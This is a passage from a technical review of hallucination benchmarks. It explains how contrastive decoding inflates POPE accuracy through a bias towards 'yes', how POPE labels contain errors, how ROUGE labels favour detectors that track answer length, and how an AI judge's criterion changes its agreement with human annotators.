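The method depends on the degraded run making the right mistakes. Suppose a model scores "yes" at 1.0 and "no" at 1.5, so it would answer "no". Adding noise to the image makes the object hard to detect, and the scores become −0.5 and 2.0. With α = 1, the final scores are 2.5 for "yes" and 1.0 for "no", so the answer flips to "yes" whether or not the object is there.

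### Why the scores rose

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that this is what happens on POPE. With greedy decoding on the random MSCOCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an accuracy of 87.1% and answered "yes" 39.2% of the time. VCD raised the accuracy to 88.6% and the "yes" share to 46.4%. Half of the right answers are "yes", so if a model leans towards "no", almost any shift towards "yes" can raise its accuracy.

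The same push towards "yes" lowers accuracy when the model already leans that way. On adversarial questions about GQA, another image collection, greedy decoding had 80.9% accuracy and answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD increased the "yes" share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell to 78.0%.

Given noisy images, the model answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the random MSCOCO questions, presumably because it could no longer detect the objects. These degraded runs were supposed to provoke hallucinations, which on POPE would mean more false "yes" answers. Because they lean towards "no" instead, subtracting them helps push the final answer towards "yes".

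To test whether pushing the model toward "yes" could produce the gains by itself, Yin and colleagues built two sham methods that don't address hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On the random MSCOCO questions, the prompt scored 87.6%, slightly below SID's 87.9%, and the forced "yes" scored 89.6%, above VCD. On the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, the two sham methods scored 90.2% and 90.0%, above VCD's 89.2%.

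Their second explanation concerns the cut-off. When asked whether an image contained a cell phone, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no", the right answer, 91.2%. Greedy decoding always answers "no", but sampling answers "yes" about one time in eleven. With β at its usual value of 0.1, the cut-off removes any token with a probability below 9.12%, including "yes", so the model always answers "no". The cut-off has in effect turned sampling into greedy decoding, which was already 3.5 points more accurate than ordinary sampling on the random MSCOCO questions.

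When a paper compares its method, cut-off included, with plain sampling, part of its gain therefore comes from the cut-off, and the size of that part varies. On the adversarial GQA questions, the cut-off alone raised the accuracy of sampling by 1.2 points, and full VCD raised it by 1.3. On the random MSCOCO questions, the cut-off accounted for only 1.8 of VCD's 4.2 points. Yin and colleagues' claim that the cut-off explains nearly all of the gains is too strong for the random MSCOCO questions, although VCD also increased the share of "yes" answers there from 39.8% to 46.4%.

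### What accuracy hides

Accuracy and the "yes" share together reveal how often a model says "yes" to absent objects. Let *t* be the share of present objects that get a "yes" and *f* the share of absent objects that do, which is the false-positive rate. When half of the questions concern present objects:

- "yes" share = (t + f) / 2
- accuracy = (t + 1 − f) / 2

Subtracting the second from the first gives **f = "yes" share − accuracy + 0.5**. Adding them gives t = "yes" share + accuracy − 0.5. The calculation is this reference's own. The last two columns of the table apply it to Yin and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding.

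| Questions | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" share | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | Unmodified | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| | SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 80.2% | 4.4% |
| | Sham prompt | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% |
| | Forced "yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% |
| GQA, adversarial | Unmodified | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
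| | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |
| | SID | 79.9% | 57.8% | 87.7% | 27.9% |
| | Sham prompt | 80.5% | 55.9% | 86.4% | 25.4% |
| | Forced "yes" | 76.4% | 65.9% | 92.3% | 39.5% |

On the random MSCOCO questions, VCD, a method for reducing hallucinations, raised the hallucination rate from 2.1% to 7.8%. Its accuracy still rose, because it correctly answered "yes" for about 130 more objects that were present and wrongly answered "yes" for about 85 more that were absent.

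The tradeoff could still suit some users, but POPE's even split between present and absent objects makes it look better than it would if fewer of the objects were present. At the same rates, VCD is more accurate than the unmodified model only if more than about 40% of the questions are about objects that are present. If only 10% were, using VCD would lower accuracy from 95.7% to 91.5%, and 45% of its "yes" answers would be wrong, compared with 20% of the unmodified model's.

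The formula can also expose misprints. Yin and colleagues report that SID's degraded run reached 79.0% accuracy on the random MSCOCO questions with 23.6% "yes" answers. These figures would make the false-positive rate negative, so at least one of them must be wrong.

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), which introduced VCD, already contained signs of the problem. On one set of adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.1% with VCD. Recall rose from 79.2% to 88.8%, but precision fell from 73.2% to 70.8%. These figures imply that the model wrongly answered "yes" for 36.6% of absent objects, up from 29.0%.

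### Wrong labels

All these rates assume POPE's labels are right. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the 500 MSCOCO images. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For instance, a scooter counted as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. Of the "no" answers, only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous, mostly because the original annotators had missed something small or partly hidden.

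These errors favour models that often answer "yes", because their answers are more likely to match a wrong "yes" label. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" to 54.0% of the questions, had the best average F1 of 17 models on the original labels but came tenth on the corrected ones. The larger InternVL2.5-78B, which answered "yes" to 43.7%, moved from twelfth to second. Correcting the labels also almost doubled the number of false "yes" answers on the random questions for most models.

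Among the random questions, only 0.3% of the "no" labels were wrong and 1.3% were ambiguous, too few to explain the 5.7-point rise in false "yes" answers with VCD. But about 140 of the 1,500 "yes" labels were wrong, so some of the roughly 130 objects labeled present that VCD newly confirmed may not have been in the images.

As models improve, a growing share of their apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. *SpecLook* (2026), a paper on faster image-inspecting agents, reports 234 cases in which its system answered after a single look at the image and POPE counted the answer as wrong. With the corrected labels, 137 of those answers were right, 41 were excluded as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong.

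RePOPE is no longer balanced. In its random set, the correct answer is "yes" for 1,159 of the 2,774 remaining questions, so the formula for *f* becomes *f* = 0.5 + ("yes" share − accuracy) / (2 × the share of questions about absent objects).

### Does any contrastive method work?

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the critique by examining the internals of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They took the MSCOCO questions the model had answered "yes" and measured how far each method pushed the answer towards "yes" or "no". A useful method would push the hallucinated answers towards "no" and leave the correct ones alone. VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes", and its push separated hallucinated from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than chance. ICD and SID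 separated them somewhat better, with AUROCs of 0.639 and 0.691, but SID still pushed most hallucinated answers towards "yes".

They then replaced the contrastive adjustment with a single constant for all 9,000 questions. The best constant reached 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods. They chose the constant using the same questions they tested it on, which slightly inflates its accuracy, but tuning one number leaves little room to overfit 9,000 answers.

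These results are strong evidence against VCD, but not against every contrastive method. In *CONCOR*, Chen and colleagues also attribute VCD's gains to a bias towards "yes". In their POPE test, VCD raised false "yes" answers from 8.1% to 10.4% and barely changed accuracy. However, as noted earlier, AvisC reduced false "yes" answers and also confirmed more present objects, which a bias towards "yes" alone could not do.

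They also devised a test in which a bias towards "yes" does not help. The model is shown an image and picks which of five objects is present. The four wrong options include objects that often appear with the correct one. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 images.

| Method | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 71.1% | – | – |
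| VCD | 69.2% | 62 | 100 |
| ICD | 77.5% | 135 | 8 |
| SID | 81.5% | 288 | 81 |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 255 | 15 |

SID therefore has some real ability to tell present objects from absent ones, even though it inflates the share of "yes" answers on POPE. The result holds less well on InstructBLIP-13B, where the unmodified model chose correctly only 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and ICD reduced this to 12.8%. That model may have had trouble with the format itself.

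Free captions avoid the "yes" bias, and the evidence from them is mixed. Yin and colleagues found that VCD raised the share of captions with a false object from 21.6% to 25.4% under greedy decoding, and SID raised it to 24.9%. Bendre and colleagues compared sampling, greedy decoding, VCD and SID on LLaVA-1.5 and two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Greedy decoding had the fewest false objects on all three. On Qwen2.5-VL, for example, 22.8% of captions had a false object with greedy decoding, compared with 28.8% with VCD and 31.2% with plain sampling. Bendre and colleagues report neither recall nor caption length, so differences in how detailed the captions were might explain part of the gap.

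*MaskCD* (Deng and Yang, 2025) provides the best contrary evidence. Its method produces the degraded run by switching off the attention heads that attend most to the image. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with a false object fell from 50.2% to 40.6%, while VCD raised it to 55.6%. The reported precision and F1 imply that recall rose slightly, from about 75% to 77%, so the improvement did not come from leaving out real objects. On Qwen-VL, the share fell much further, from 50.8% to 12.4%, but the implied recall also fell, from about 58% to 50%.

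On POPE, the same method made LLaVA-1.5 hallucinate more. Its accuracy on adversarial questions rose from 78.6% to 79.6%, but the accuracy and recall figures imply that it said "yes" to 28% of absent objects, up from 15%. A model can therefore name fewer false objects when it describes an image and still confirm more of them when asked, so neither test can replace the other.

### What papers report now

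Some researchers now report the bias towards "yes". In *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, Liu, Deng and Zach (2025) measure how far the share of "yes" answers is from 50%. Their method, which takes the answer from whichever layer of the model looks most reliable, reduced this gap by 8.81% on average and raised accuracy by 4.82%. They also found that models favoured "yes" on GQA questions even without an image, which suggests that the bias comes partly from the language model.

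The gap is a useful warning sign, but closing it does not mean the model hallucinates less. When Yin and colleagues applied the forced "yes" to LLaVA-1.5-13B on popular MSCOCO questions, the "yes" share rose from 39.4% to 50.2%, which almost closed the gap, and accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6%. But by the formula above, the false-positive rate more than tripled, from 3.4% to 11.6%. Reporting that rate would show the increase directly and take no more space in a table.

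Many papers still omit both. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes higher POPE accuracy to mean fewer hallucinations. Detector papers, including *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), also use the benchmark. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a mitigation method called ReBind. The paper's first results table gives POPE accuracy and F1 for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023, but not the "yes" share.

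Accuracy and F1 are enough to approximate the missing rate. On adversarial questions, ReBind reduced LLaVA-1.5's false "yes" answers from about 25% to 21% and raised its correct "yes" answers from about 77% to 88%, so it did more than make the model answer "yes" more often.

A bigger worry is that Hu and colleagues' baseline may be too low. Their unmodified LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.5% on random questions, and ReBind scored 90.5%. Yin and colleagues measured 83.6% to 84.6% for the same model with sampling, depending on the image collection, but 87.1% to 89.4% with greedy decoding. Most of the seven-point gain could disappear against a greedy baseline like theirs. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 86.1% unmodified, ReBind added 1.7 points.

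## Question answering: detectors judged by word overlap

A question such as "When was *Pride and Prejudice* written?" has many acceptable answers, unlike POPE's yes-or-no questions, so a program needs a rule for deciding whether an answer matches the reference. Many researchers have tested hallucination detectors with a rule that counts the words an answer shares with the reference. This rule tends to mark long answers as hallucinations even when they are correct, so a detector can get a high AUROC by flagging long answers.

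The usual test has four steps:

1. Researchers take questions with short reference answers from a public collection, such as TriviaQA (trivia questions) or NQ-Open (real Google searches).
2. A language model answers each question.
3. A labelling rule compares each answer with the reference and marks it as correct or hallucinated.
4. The detector scores each answer without seeing the reference, and the researchers compute the AUROC of its scores against the labels.

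In this kind of test, a hallucination is simply an answer that the rule in step 3 marks as wrong.

### How ROUGE-L labels an answer

ROUGE is a family of metrics from 2004 for grading summaries. The version called ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has *c* words, the answer *n* words and the reference *m* words, then precision is c/n, recall is c/m, and their F1 is:

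**ROUGE-L = 2c / (n + m)**

Researchers pick a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, and label every answer below it a hallucination.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of word overlap misjudging a correct answer. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813". The reply has 12 words and shares one with the reference, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as a hallucination. The bare answer "1813" would score 1.

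With a one-word reference, no answer of more than five words can reach the 0.3 threshold, however accurate it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists four earlier studies that set the threshold at 0.5, which no answer of more than three words can reach with a one-word reference.

Length is the most common cause of error, but there are others. "Elevation" scores zero against the reference "relief", although both are acceptable names for what a topographic map shows. A wrong answer can also pass as correct, as when "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

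### Perplexity and semantic entropy

Many detectors rest on the idea that a model is less certain when it makes something up. The simplest measure of this is perplexity. A language model gives each token a probability as it writes, and for an answer of *L* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₗ:

**perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ log pᵢ)**

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the geometric mean is 0.4 and the perplexity is 2.5. A detector based on perplexity flags answers with high values.

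Perplexity averages over tokens, but some detectors use the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11 at any length, while the probability of the whole answer is 35% for ten tokens and 12% for twenty. Such a detector rates longer answers as less certain even when the model gives every token the same probability.

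A model can also be unsure of its wording while being sure of the fact. It may hesitate between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which lowers the probability of each. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings. The model answers the same question several times, often ten, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If *p* is the share of the probability that falls in each group, then:

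**semantic entropy = −Σ p log p**

If all ten answers mean Paris, the entropy is 0. If the Paris group has a share of 0.8 and the Lyon group has 0.2, the entropy is 0.50. If ten equally likely answers all differ in meaning, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the model's answer is a guess.

Neither method can catch an error that the model makes confidently every time. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* studies errors of this kind, which current detectors miss. They arise when a model has learned a misleading association, such as one between surnames and nationalities.

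### Measures of form used as labels for truth

Chakraborty and colleagues classify ROUGE as a plausibility metric, and for captions they classify perplexity the same way. This makes sense because ROUGE measures how closely a text resembles a reference, and perplexity reflects how closely it resembles what a language model would expect. But researchers testing detectors have used ROUGE to decide which answers are true. When they test perplexity against those labels, a high AUROC may show only that the two measures of resemblance agree.

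Plausibility metrics can detect answers that are garbled, cut off or in the wrong format, and they can show whether a mitigation method has made a model's writing less natural. But a higher score isn't always better, because a false answer is more deceptive when it sounds normal, while garbled writing makes the problem easier to notice. A plausibility score therefore means little without a separate measure of whether the content is correct.

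Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025) combine two such measures in *Catch Me If You Can*. They had Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, explain its answers to 999 reasoning questions, and scored each explanation for plausibility and faithfulness. They call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, which is a narrower sense than being supported by a source. An explanation counts as hallucinated if it scores at least 4 for plausibility and at most 2 for faithfulness, which picks out the explanations most likely to mislead.

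However, the scores are crude. An explanation gains plausibility points for having at least 10 tokens, having at least 20, using markers such as "first" and "second", reusing keywords from the question, and overlap between neighbouring sentences. It gains faithfulness points for sharing keywords with the question, containing the model's own answer, overlap between steps, and using words such as "therefore". None of these rules checks the reasoning. Keywords and overlap raise both scores, so an explanation is unlikely to score high on one and low on the other.

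The resulting hallucination rate was 0.5%, or about five explanations. This is weak evidence of sound reasoning, because in the same paper's robustness tests the model's answers matched the reference exactly only about 1% of the time. Exact matching is strict, but the paper doesn't explain how this figure fits with the accuracy above 70% reported in its abstract.

### The same detectors with different labels

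Janiak and colleagues tested how much detectors' measured performance depends on ROUGE. They had two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD. They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini, which compared the answer's meaning with that of the reference. The answers and the detectors' scores stayed the same, so any difference in AUROC came from the labels.

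Besides perplexity and semantic entropy, the study tested four other detectors. Length-normalized entropy averages the uncertainty per token over several answers. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal states vary between answers. LogDet and eRank measure how spread out the internal states are within a single answer.

The table shows AUROCs under ROUGE labels and then under the judge's labels, for answers the models wrote without seeing examples. The last row uses the answer's length in tokens as the detector.

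| Detector | Mistral, NQ-Open | Mistral, average of three datasets | Llama, average of three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 → 0.584 | 0.737 → 0.570 | 0.715 → 0.725 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 → 0.645 | 0.679 → 0.633 | 0.547 → 0.617 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 → 0.729 | 0.782 → 0.712 | 0.751 → 0.760 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 → 0.669 | 0.817 → 0.656 | 0.763 → 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 → 0.678 | 0.765 → 0.611 | 0.765 → 0.638 |
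| LogDet | 0.628 → 0.508 | 0.678 → 0.544 | 0.545 → 0.520 |
| Answer length | 0.934 → 0.634 | 0.908 → 0.644 | 0.790 → 0.643 |

Every detector's score fell on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, where the two labels disagreed widely. ROUGE marked 7.8% of the answers as correct, while the judge marked 39.0% as correct. Mistral often wrote full sentences, although the prompt asked for answers "as briefly as possible".

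Llama's scores changed less. Semantic entropy's score fell slightly on NQ-Open, from 0.778 to 0.742, hardly changed on SQuAD, and rose on TriviaQA, from 0.769 to 0.832. The average scores for perplexity and length-normalized entropy also rose. ROUGE labels can therefore make a fairly good detector look worse than it is.

The abstract reports a drop of "up to 45.9%", which refers to perplexity's AUROC with Mistral on NQ-Open. This figure divides the fall of 0.268 by the final score, while dividing by the original score gives 31%. Neither percentage suits AUROC, because random guessing scores 0.5 and not zero. Perplexity's margin over chance shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

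The case against ROUGE depends on the judge being more accurate. To check this, three volunteers labelled each of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open questions. The following counts are the only ones that fit the reported precision and recall. The volunteers found 70 hallucinations and 130 sound answers. ROUGE and the judge each flagged 67 of the 70 hallucinations, but ROUGE also flagged 100 of the 130 sound answers, while the judge flagged 24.

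According to the paper's appendix, Janiak and colleagues chose these 200 answers from cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, although the counts imply that the two agreed on at least 70 of them. A sample with so many disagreements probably makes ROUGE look worse than it would on ordinary answers. The judge also wrongly flagged nearly a fifth of the sound answers, and its labels depend on its instructions.

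The judge sorted answers into "correct", "incorrect" and "refuse", and Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. This hardly affects the Mistral results on NQ-Open in the table, because the model refused only 72 of the 3,610 questions. But when the prompt included five sample answers, Llama refused 692 questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers counted as hallucinations. A detector could score well on such a set partly by recognizing the standard wording of a refusal.

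The sample answers also brought the ROUGE and judge labels closer together, because they showed the models how short an answer should be. With these samples, the average AUROC of perplexity on Llama was almost the same under ROUGE (0.783) and the judge (0.784). On Mistral, it still fell from 0.777 under ROUGE to 0.635 under the judge.

Replacing ROUGE with BERTScore, a newer similarity metric, did not help. BERTScore compares meanings, so it can match different words that are related, but it can also match "23 episodes" with "24 episodes" when only one is correct. Janiak and colleagues measured how well each metric separated the answers the judge had marked correct from the rest. BERTScore had an AUROC of 0.769 on Llama and 0.730 on Mistral, lower than ROUGE's 0.878 and 0.825.

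ROUGE thus ranks answers fairly well, and much of the error comes from the threshold. Santilli and colleagues likewise found that agreement between ROUGE-L and human labels changed sharply with the threshold, and that the best threshold depended on the dataset and how wordy the model was. Researchers who want to keep ROUGE would need human labels to set the threshold for each new combination of dataset and model.

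### Answer length as a detector

The last row of the table suggests that the ROUGE labels partly reflected answer length. Under those labels, counting tokens beat all six detectors in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Under the judge's labels, its average AUROC fell to about 0.64 on both models. That is still above chance, because wrong answers tend to be longer, and it beats three of the six detectors on Llama and four on Mistral.

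Other simple length measures did better when the models had seen sample answers. On Mistral, the average length of ten answers to the same question had an AUROC of 0.713 under the judge's labels, behind only semantic entropy at 0.732. On Llama, the standard deviation of the ten lengths reached 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.784 for perplexity. Anyone proposing a more complex detector should show that it beats these baselines.

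Santilli and colleagues explain why a bias towards length is worse than ordinary labelling errors. If half of the answers in a test are hallucinated and the rule mislabels a random 20% of all answers, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.9 will score 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.7 will score 0.62. Both scores fall, but the better detector still ranks first.

Now suppose half of the answers are long, long answers are no more likely to be wrong, and the rule marks all the long answers, and only those, as hallucinated. A detector that just counts words has a true AUROC of 0.5 but a measured AUROC of 1. A detector that recognizes false answers regardless of their length will have a measured AUROC of about 0.5. When errors in the labels depend on something that also affects a detector's score, even the ranking of detectors becomes unreliable, and testing on more answers doesn't fix it.

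Santilli and colleagues tested this with eight detection methods, four models, four datasets and seven labelling rules. The ranking of the methods changed with the rule. Length baselines were competitive under rules based on word or representation similarity, but came last under an AI judge. AI judges also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers. Length baselines did better under a judge in Janiak and colleagues' tests, so how useful length is for detection probably depends on the model and the prompt.

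ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference that appears in the answer, does not penalize extra words. With a threshold of 1, it matched human judgments better than the usual ROUGE scores did. But a model can score well by listing several possible answers if one is right. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend AI judges, if researchers first check them against human labels. They also warn against using the same model as both judge and detector, because it is likely to make the same mistakes in both roles.

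The scores of several established detectors correlate strongly with answer length. In Janiak and colleagues' data, the correlation was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral for Eigenscore, and 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy's weaker correlation may help explain why its performance fell less when the labels changed.

Janiak and colleagues tested the effect of length most directly by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no facts. On NQ-Open, the AUROC under ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four, although the detector had become no better at recognizing false answers. The detector was apparently perplexity, since the starting score is the same as perplexity's.

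Perplexity's high score on Mistral is also odd because its correlation with length was negative (−0.42), so long answers tended to have low perplexity. ROUGE marks long answers as hallucinated, so a detector that flags high perplexity should have scored below 0.5. None of the 216 AUROCs in the paper's full results is below 0.5, although several are very close to it. Janiak and colleagues probably reversed any detector that ranked answers the wrong way round, as Cherif did in *HalluScan*. If so, the 0.852 came from treating the Mistral answers with the lowest perplexity as the likely hallucinations.

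### Detectors on new data

Better labels do not help if a detector has learned the peculiarities of one dataset. Probes, small classifiers trained to recognize hallucinations from a model's internal states, are particularly at risk of this. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska and colleagues examined several probes and ReDeEP, a leading method that estimates whether a model is relying on the documents it was given or on its own memory. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked hallucinations in answers based on supplied material.

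ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.732 on LLaMA-2-7B's outputs in RAGTruth, but RAGTruth mixes three tasks with very different hallucination rates. When the model had to turn structured data into prose (data-to-text), 86% of its outputs contained a hallucination, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. A rule that flagged every data-to-text output and nothing else scored 0.712. Within the tasks, ReDeEP scored 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data-to-text, where it did worse than chance.

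A probe could easily learn the same shortcut. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data, and a linear probe on the model's internal states identified these prompts perfectly.

Five detectors that Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned on RAGTruth performed much worse on SQuAD, where all five scored between 0.48 and 0.56. A simple linear probe fell from 0.795 on RAGTruth to 0.514 on SQuAD, and ReDeEP scored 0.516 on SQuAD.

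Besides the cross-dataset tests and naive baselines mentioned earlier, they propose three controls. The first is to compare a complex detector with a simple linear probe, which often did as well. The second is to check that a supposed truth signal is logically consistent, since earlier work found that adding a negation to test sentences reduced one probe, SAPLMA, to chance. The third is to try to have the detector identify the false part of an answer, which is harder to do by recognizing the type of task.

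Work from 2026 has mostly supported these doubts. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained two kinds of probe on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third, and neither kind transferred reliably. *PARALLAX* (2026) attributes part of the apparent progress to tests that give a model ready-made answers instead of having it write its own, which inflated AUROC by up to 0.43 on four of six datasets. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a signal separated prepared pairs of true and false answers with an AUROC of 0.943 but scored 0.477 on answers the model generated itself.

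*PARALLAX* also found that two probes reached 0.91 on another dataset, HaluBench, so internal states seem to carry some useful information. But on RAGTruth, every method it tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a much better result on RAGTruth, using a probe trained on the internal states of a second model that reads the finished answer. The probe scored 0.894 on all tasks pooled and 0.859 when averaged over the separate tasks, so differences in hallucination rates between tasks explain only a small part of its success. These scores do not show that the probe would work on another dataset, and switching to a different reading model would require training a new probe.

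## Question answering: what AI judges are told to count

Researchers asked a small language model which city the River Yarra flows through. It answered Melbourne and added that the city is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The dataset's reference answer is just "Melbourne". An AI judge told to flag everything the reference does not support should count this answer as a hallucination, but a judge told to flag only false statements should accept it, because the added detail is true.

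In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) call the two criteria *reference faithfulness* and *factual correctness*. They argue that many tests of hallucination detectors are meant to measure factual correctness but use labels that measure reference faithfulness.

### The two criteria

Let *a* be an answer, *c* one of its claims and *R* the reference. R ⊨ c means that the reference supports the claim, R ⊭ c that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c that it contradicts the claim. An answer is a hallucination:

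- **under reference faithfulness**, if it makes at least one claim that the reference does not support: R ⊭ c
- **under factual correctness**, if it makes at least one claim that contradicts the reference, or that is specific enough to check and is false: R ⊨ ¬c, or verifiable(c) and not true(c)

The criteria agree in three of the four basic cases, shown here with possible answers to the question about the Yarra.

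| Case | Example | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer alone | "Melbourne" | Sound | Sound |
| Correct answer with a false detail | "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland" | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Wrong answer | "Sydney" | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks | "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria" | Hallucination | Sound |

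Faithfulness labels are easier to produce than labels of factual correctness because the judge needs only the reference and doesn't have to know, or look up, whether added details are true. Valjakka and colleagues class the usual ROUGE thresholds as faithfulness rules. They classify a test of semantic entropy by Farquhar and colleagues the same way. In that test, GPT-4 decided whether an answer meant the same as the expected one but did not separately check whether it was true.

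### Changing the judge's instructions

To measure how much the criterion matters, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered each question. An annotator checked all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting Wikipedia and web searches when the reference was not enough to judge a claim, and labelled 401 as hallucinations and 499 as sound.

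A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers independently, and the two agreed on 271, or 90.3%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the study reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

**κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)**

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if both people labeled at random, each at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this case, chance would give about 50% agreement, and kappa was 0.808.

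Seven AI judges then labelled the 900 answers under different instructions. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and told judges not to use outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, a detail missing from the reference did not count as a contradiction, and correct additions did not count as hallucinations. The table shows each judge's kappa with the main annotator, first under the faithfulness prompt and then under the factual-correctness prompt.

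| Judge | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 0.592 → 0.686 | 0.389 → 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 0.463 → 0.623 | 0.378 → 0.496 |
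| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 0.376 → 0.607 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

GPT-5.4's labels for Mistral's answers changed the most between prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 297 of the 300 answers (99%) as hallucinations, including 144 of the 147 sound ones. Under the other prompt, it flagged 176 (59%). The annotator flagged 51%.

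Claude Opus 4.7 changed little because it already accepted most true additions under the faithfulness prompt. This brought its labels closer to the annotators', but also suggests that the model applied the faithfulness instructions loosely. GPT-5.4 may well be the better judge of faithfulness, but the study cannot show this because the annotators labelled only factual correctness.

Llama-3-8B was the exception. With the factual-correctness prompt, its agreement improved on Gemma's answers but fell on Mistral's and its own. It became too lenient and missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers. Yet all seven judges, including Llama, had passed a check with six simple cases, one of which was a correct answer with a true addition. Passing such a check is poor evidence that a small judge will apply the rule reliably to real answers.

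### Criterion or prompt format?

The factual-correctness prompt was also longer than the faithfulness prompt and included a decision tree, which could have helped by itself. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual-correctness prompt, and ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini. The last column below is calculated from their error counts.

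| Prompt | Kappa | Sound answers flagged | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, short | 0.409 | 53.3% | 3.2% |
| Faithfulness, structured | 0.305 | 63.5% | 3.7% |
| Factual correctness, short | 0.714 | 12.0% | 16.7% |
| Factual correctness, structured | 0.739 | 11.2% | 15.0% |

The criterion made most of the difference. Adding structure barely changed the results for factual correctness and made the faithfulness prompt's agreement worse.

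The change of criterion also raised the share of hallucinations the judge missed from 3% to about 15%. A faithfulness judge catches false details easily because it flags almost every addition, true or false. A judge that allows true additions has to identify the false ones, and GPT-5-mini presumably lacked some of the facts needed to do that.

### Entailment models as labellers

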